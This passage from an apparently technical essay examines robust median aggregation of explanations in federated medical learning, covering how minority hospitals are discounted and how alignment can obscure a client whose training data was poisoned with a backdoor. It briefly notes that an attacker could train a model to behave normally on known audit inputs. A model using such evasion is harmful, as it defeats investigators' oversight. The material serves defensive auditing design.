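The median must be above 1 and at most 2, and further questions would narrow it down. The protocol checks that each answer is 0 or 1, so a hospital that lies can change a count by at most one. The first count also shows that one hospital is above 8 points, but not which one, so the server learns something about the spread as well as the median. However, *Giskard* is meant for large federations, and with only eight hospitals the noise could easily hide a difference of one.

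### What happens to an honest minority?

The median filters out the hospital at 14 points whether it is malicious or just treats cardiac patients. xFedAlign makes this worse by discarding small values before it takes the median. If a feature is among the top values at only three of eight hospitals, the other five submit zero and the median is zero, apart from noise. The prior then omits the feature, and the alignment term pulls the explanations at those three hospitals away from it, even though it matters there.

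*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured which institutions lose influence under robust rules. It used three medical datasets, keeping their real divisions into four hospitals, six regions and six imaging centres. Rules based on an unweighted median discounted whichever institution sent the most unusual model updates. On heart disease data, this was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the patients. On breast cancer and skin lesion data, it tended to be one of the larger institutions, so the rules discarded some of the most valuable data.

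Weighting the median by size creates a different problem. One centre held 53% of the skin images, so the weighted median is always whatever that centre submits. When that centre attacked, rules that depended on size lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy to the attack, compared with 2 to 4 points for rules that counted each centre once. Malkani studied model updates, but a median of explanations has the same weaknesses.

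*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that fairness collapsed under a coordinate-wise median even with IID clients, and predicts that uneven data will make this worse. It calls for rules that can distinguish minority contributions from attacks. *ProDiGy* (2025) also notes that this gets harder as honest clients differ more.

### What happens to the evidence?

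Alignment could make some attackers easier to find. If all honest clients move towards the prior, a client that doesn't will stand out more. But this catches only careless attackers, because a careful one can copy the prior.

The more worrying case is a hospital that follows the rules without knowing that somebody has corrupted its training data. Its model may start to rely on a strange feature, and an unaligned explanation might show this. With xFedAlign, the hospital's own software pulls the explanation towards the prior, and the median then removes the remaining difference, so the explanation becomes less useful to an investigator.

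Alignment may hide little at the published settings, since it reduced drift on the digits by only about 9%. A stronger penalty would produce more agreement and hide more. The most relevant test would be to plant the same backdoor with and without alignment and count how often an auditor finds the responsible client, but neither iFLASH nor xFedAlign has been tested this way.

### Keeping the disagreement

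A federation can give doctors one stable explanation without destroying the differences behind it:

1. The server chooses a set of public or synthetic test inputs and a common background dataset.
2. It explains every client model on these inputs before averaging the models. Under secure aggregation, the clients have to do this themselves.
3. It stores each client's attributions, with their signs, for every round.
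4. Doctors see the median with its spread, such as "2 points, with hospitals ranging from 1 to 14".
5. If something looks wrong, an investigator goes back to the separate explanations.

Each client's explanations add only 8 kilobytes of data per round, with 100 test patients, 20 features and four bytes per number. No real patient's record has to leave a hospital, whereas iFLASH sends the record in question to every client.

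Some systems already keep part of this information. *Explainable Federated Learning* (Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, 2026) measures how much each feature contributes to a model's performance across clients and uses the results to diagnose drift. FedXChain, by Atmoko and colleagues, keeps each client's divergence score, but the score doesn't show which feature differs or in which direction.

Keeping separate explanations can also reveal what kind of patients a hospital treats, and it conflicts with ordinary secure aggregation. As a compromise, each client could store its own explanations and send the server only a cryptographic fingerprint of them. If an investigator later asked for the explanations, the client couldn't alter them without changing the fingerprint, although it could have stored false ones from the start. An attacker who knows the test inputs could also train a model to behave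 normally on them, so a server with access to the client models should keep some inputs secret.

xFedAlign could work in much the same way. With β set to zero, its clients would still produce compact summaries and the server could still publish their median. On the digits, drift would be 0.093 instead of 0.084, and the deletion and insertion scores would barely change. If the server also kept the separate summaries, the federation would give up very little agreement and an investigator would still be able to see which hospital was different.
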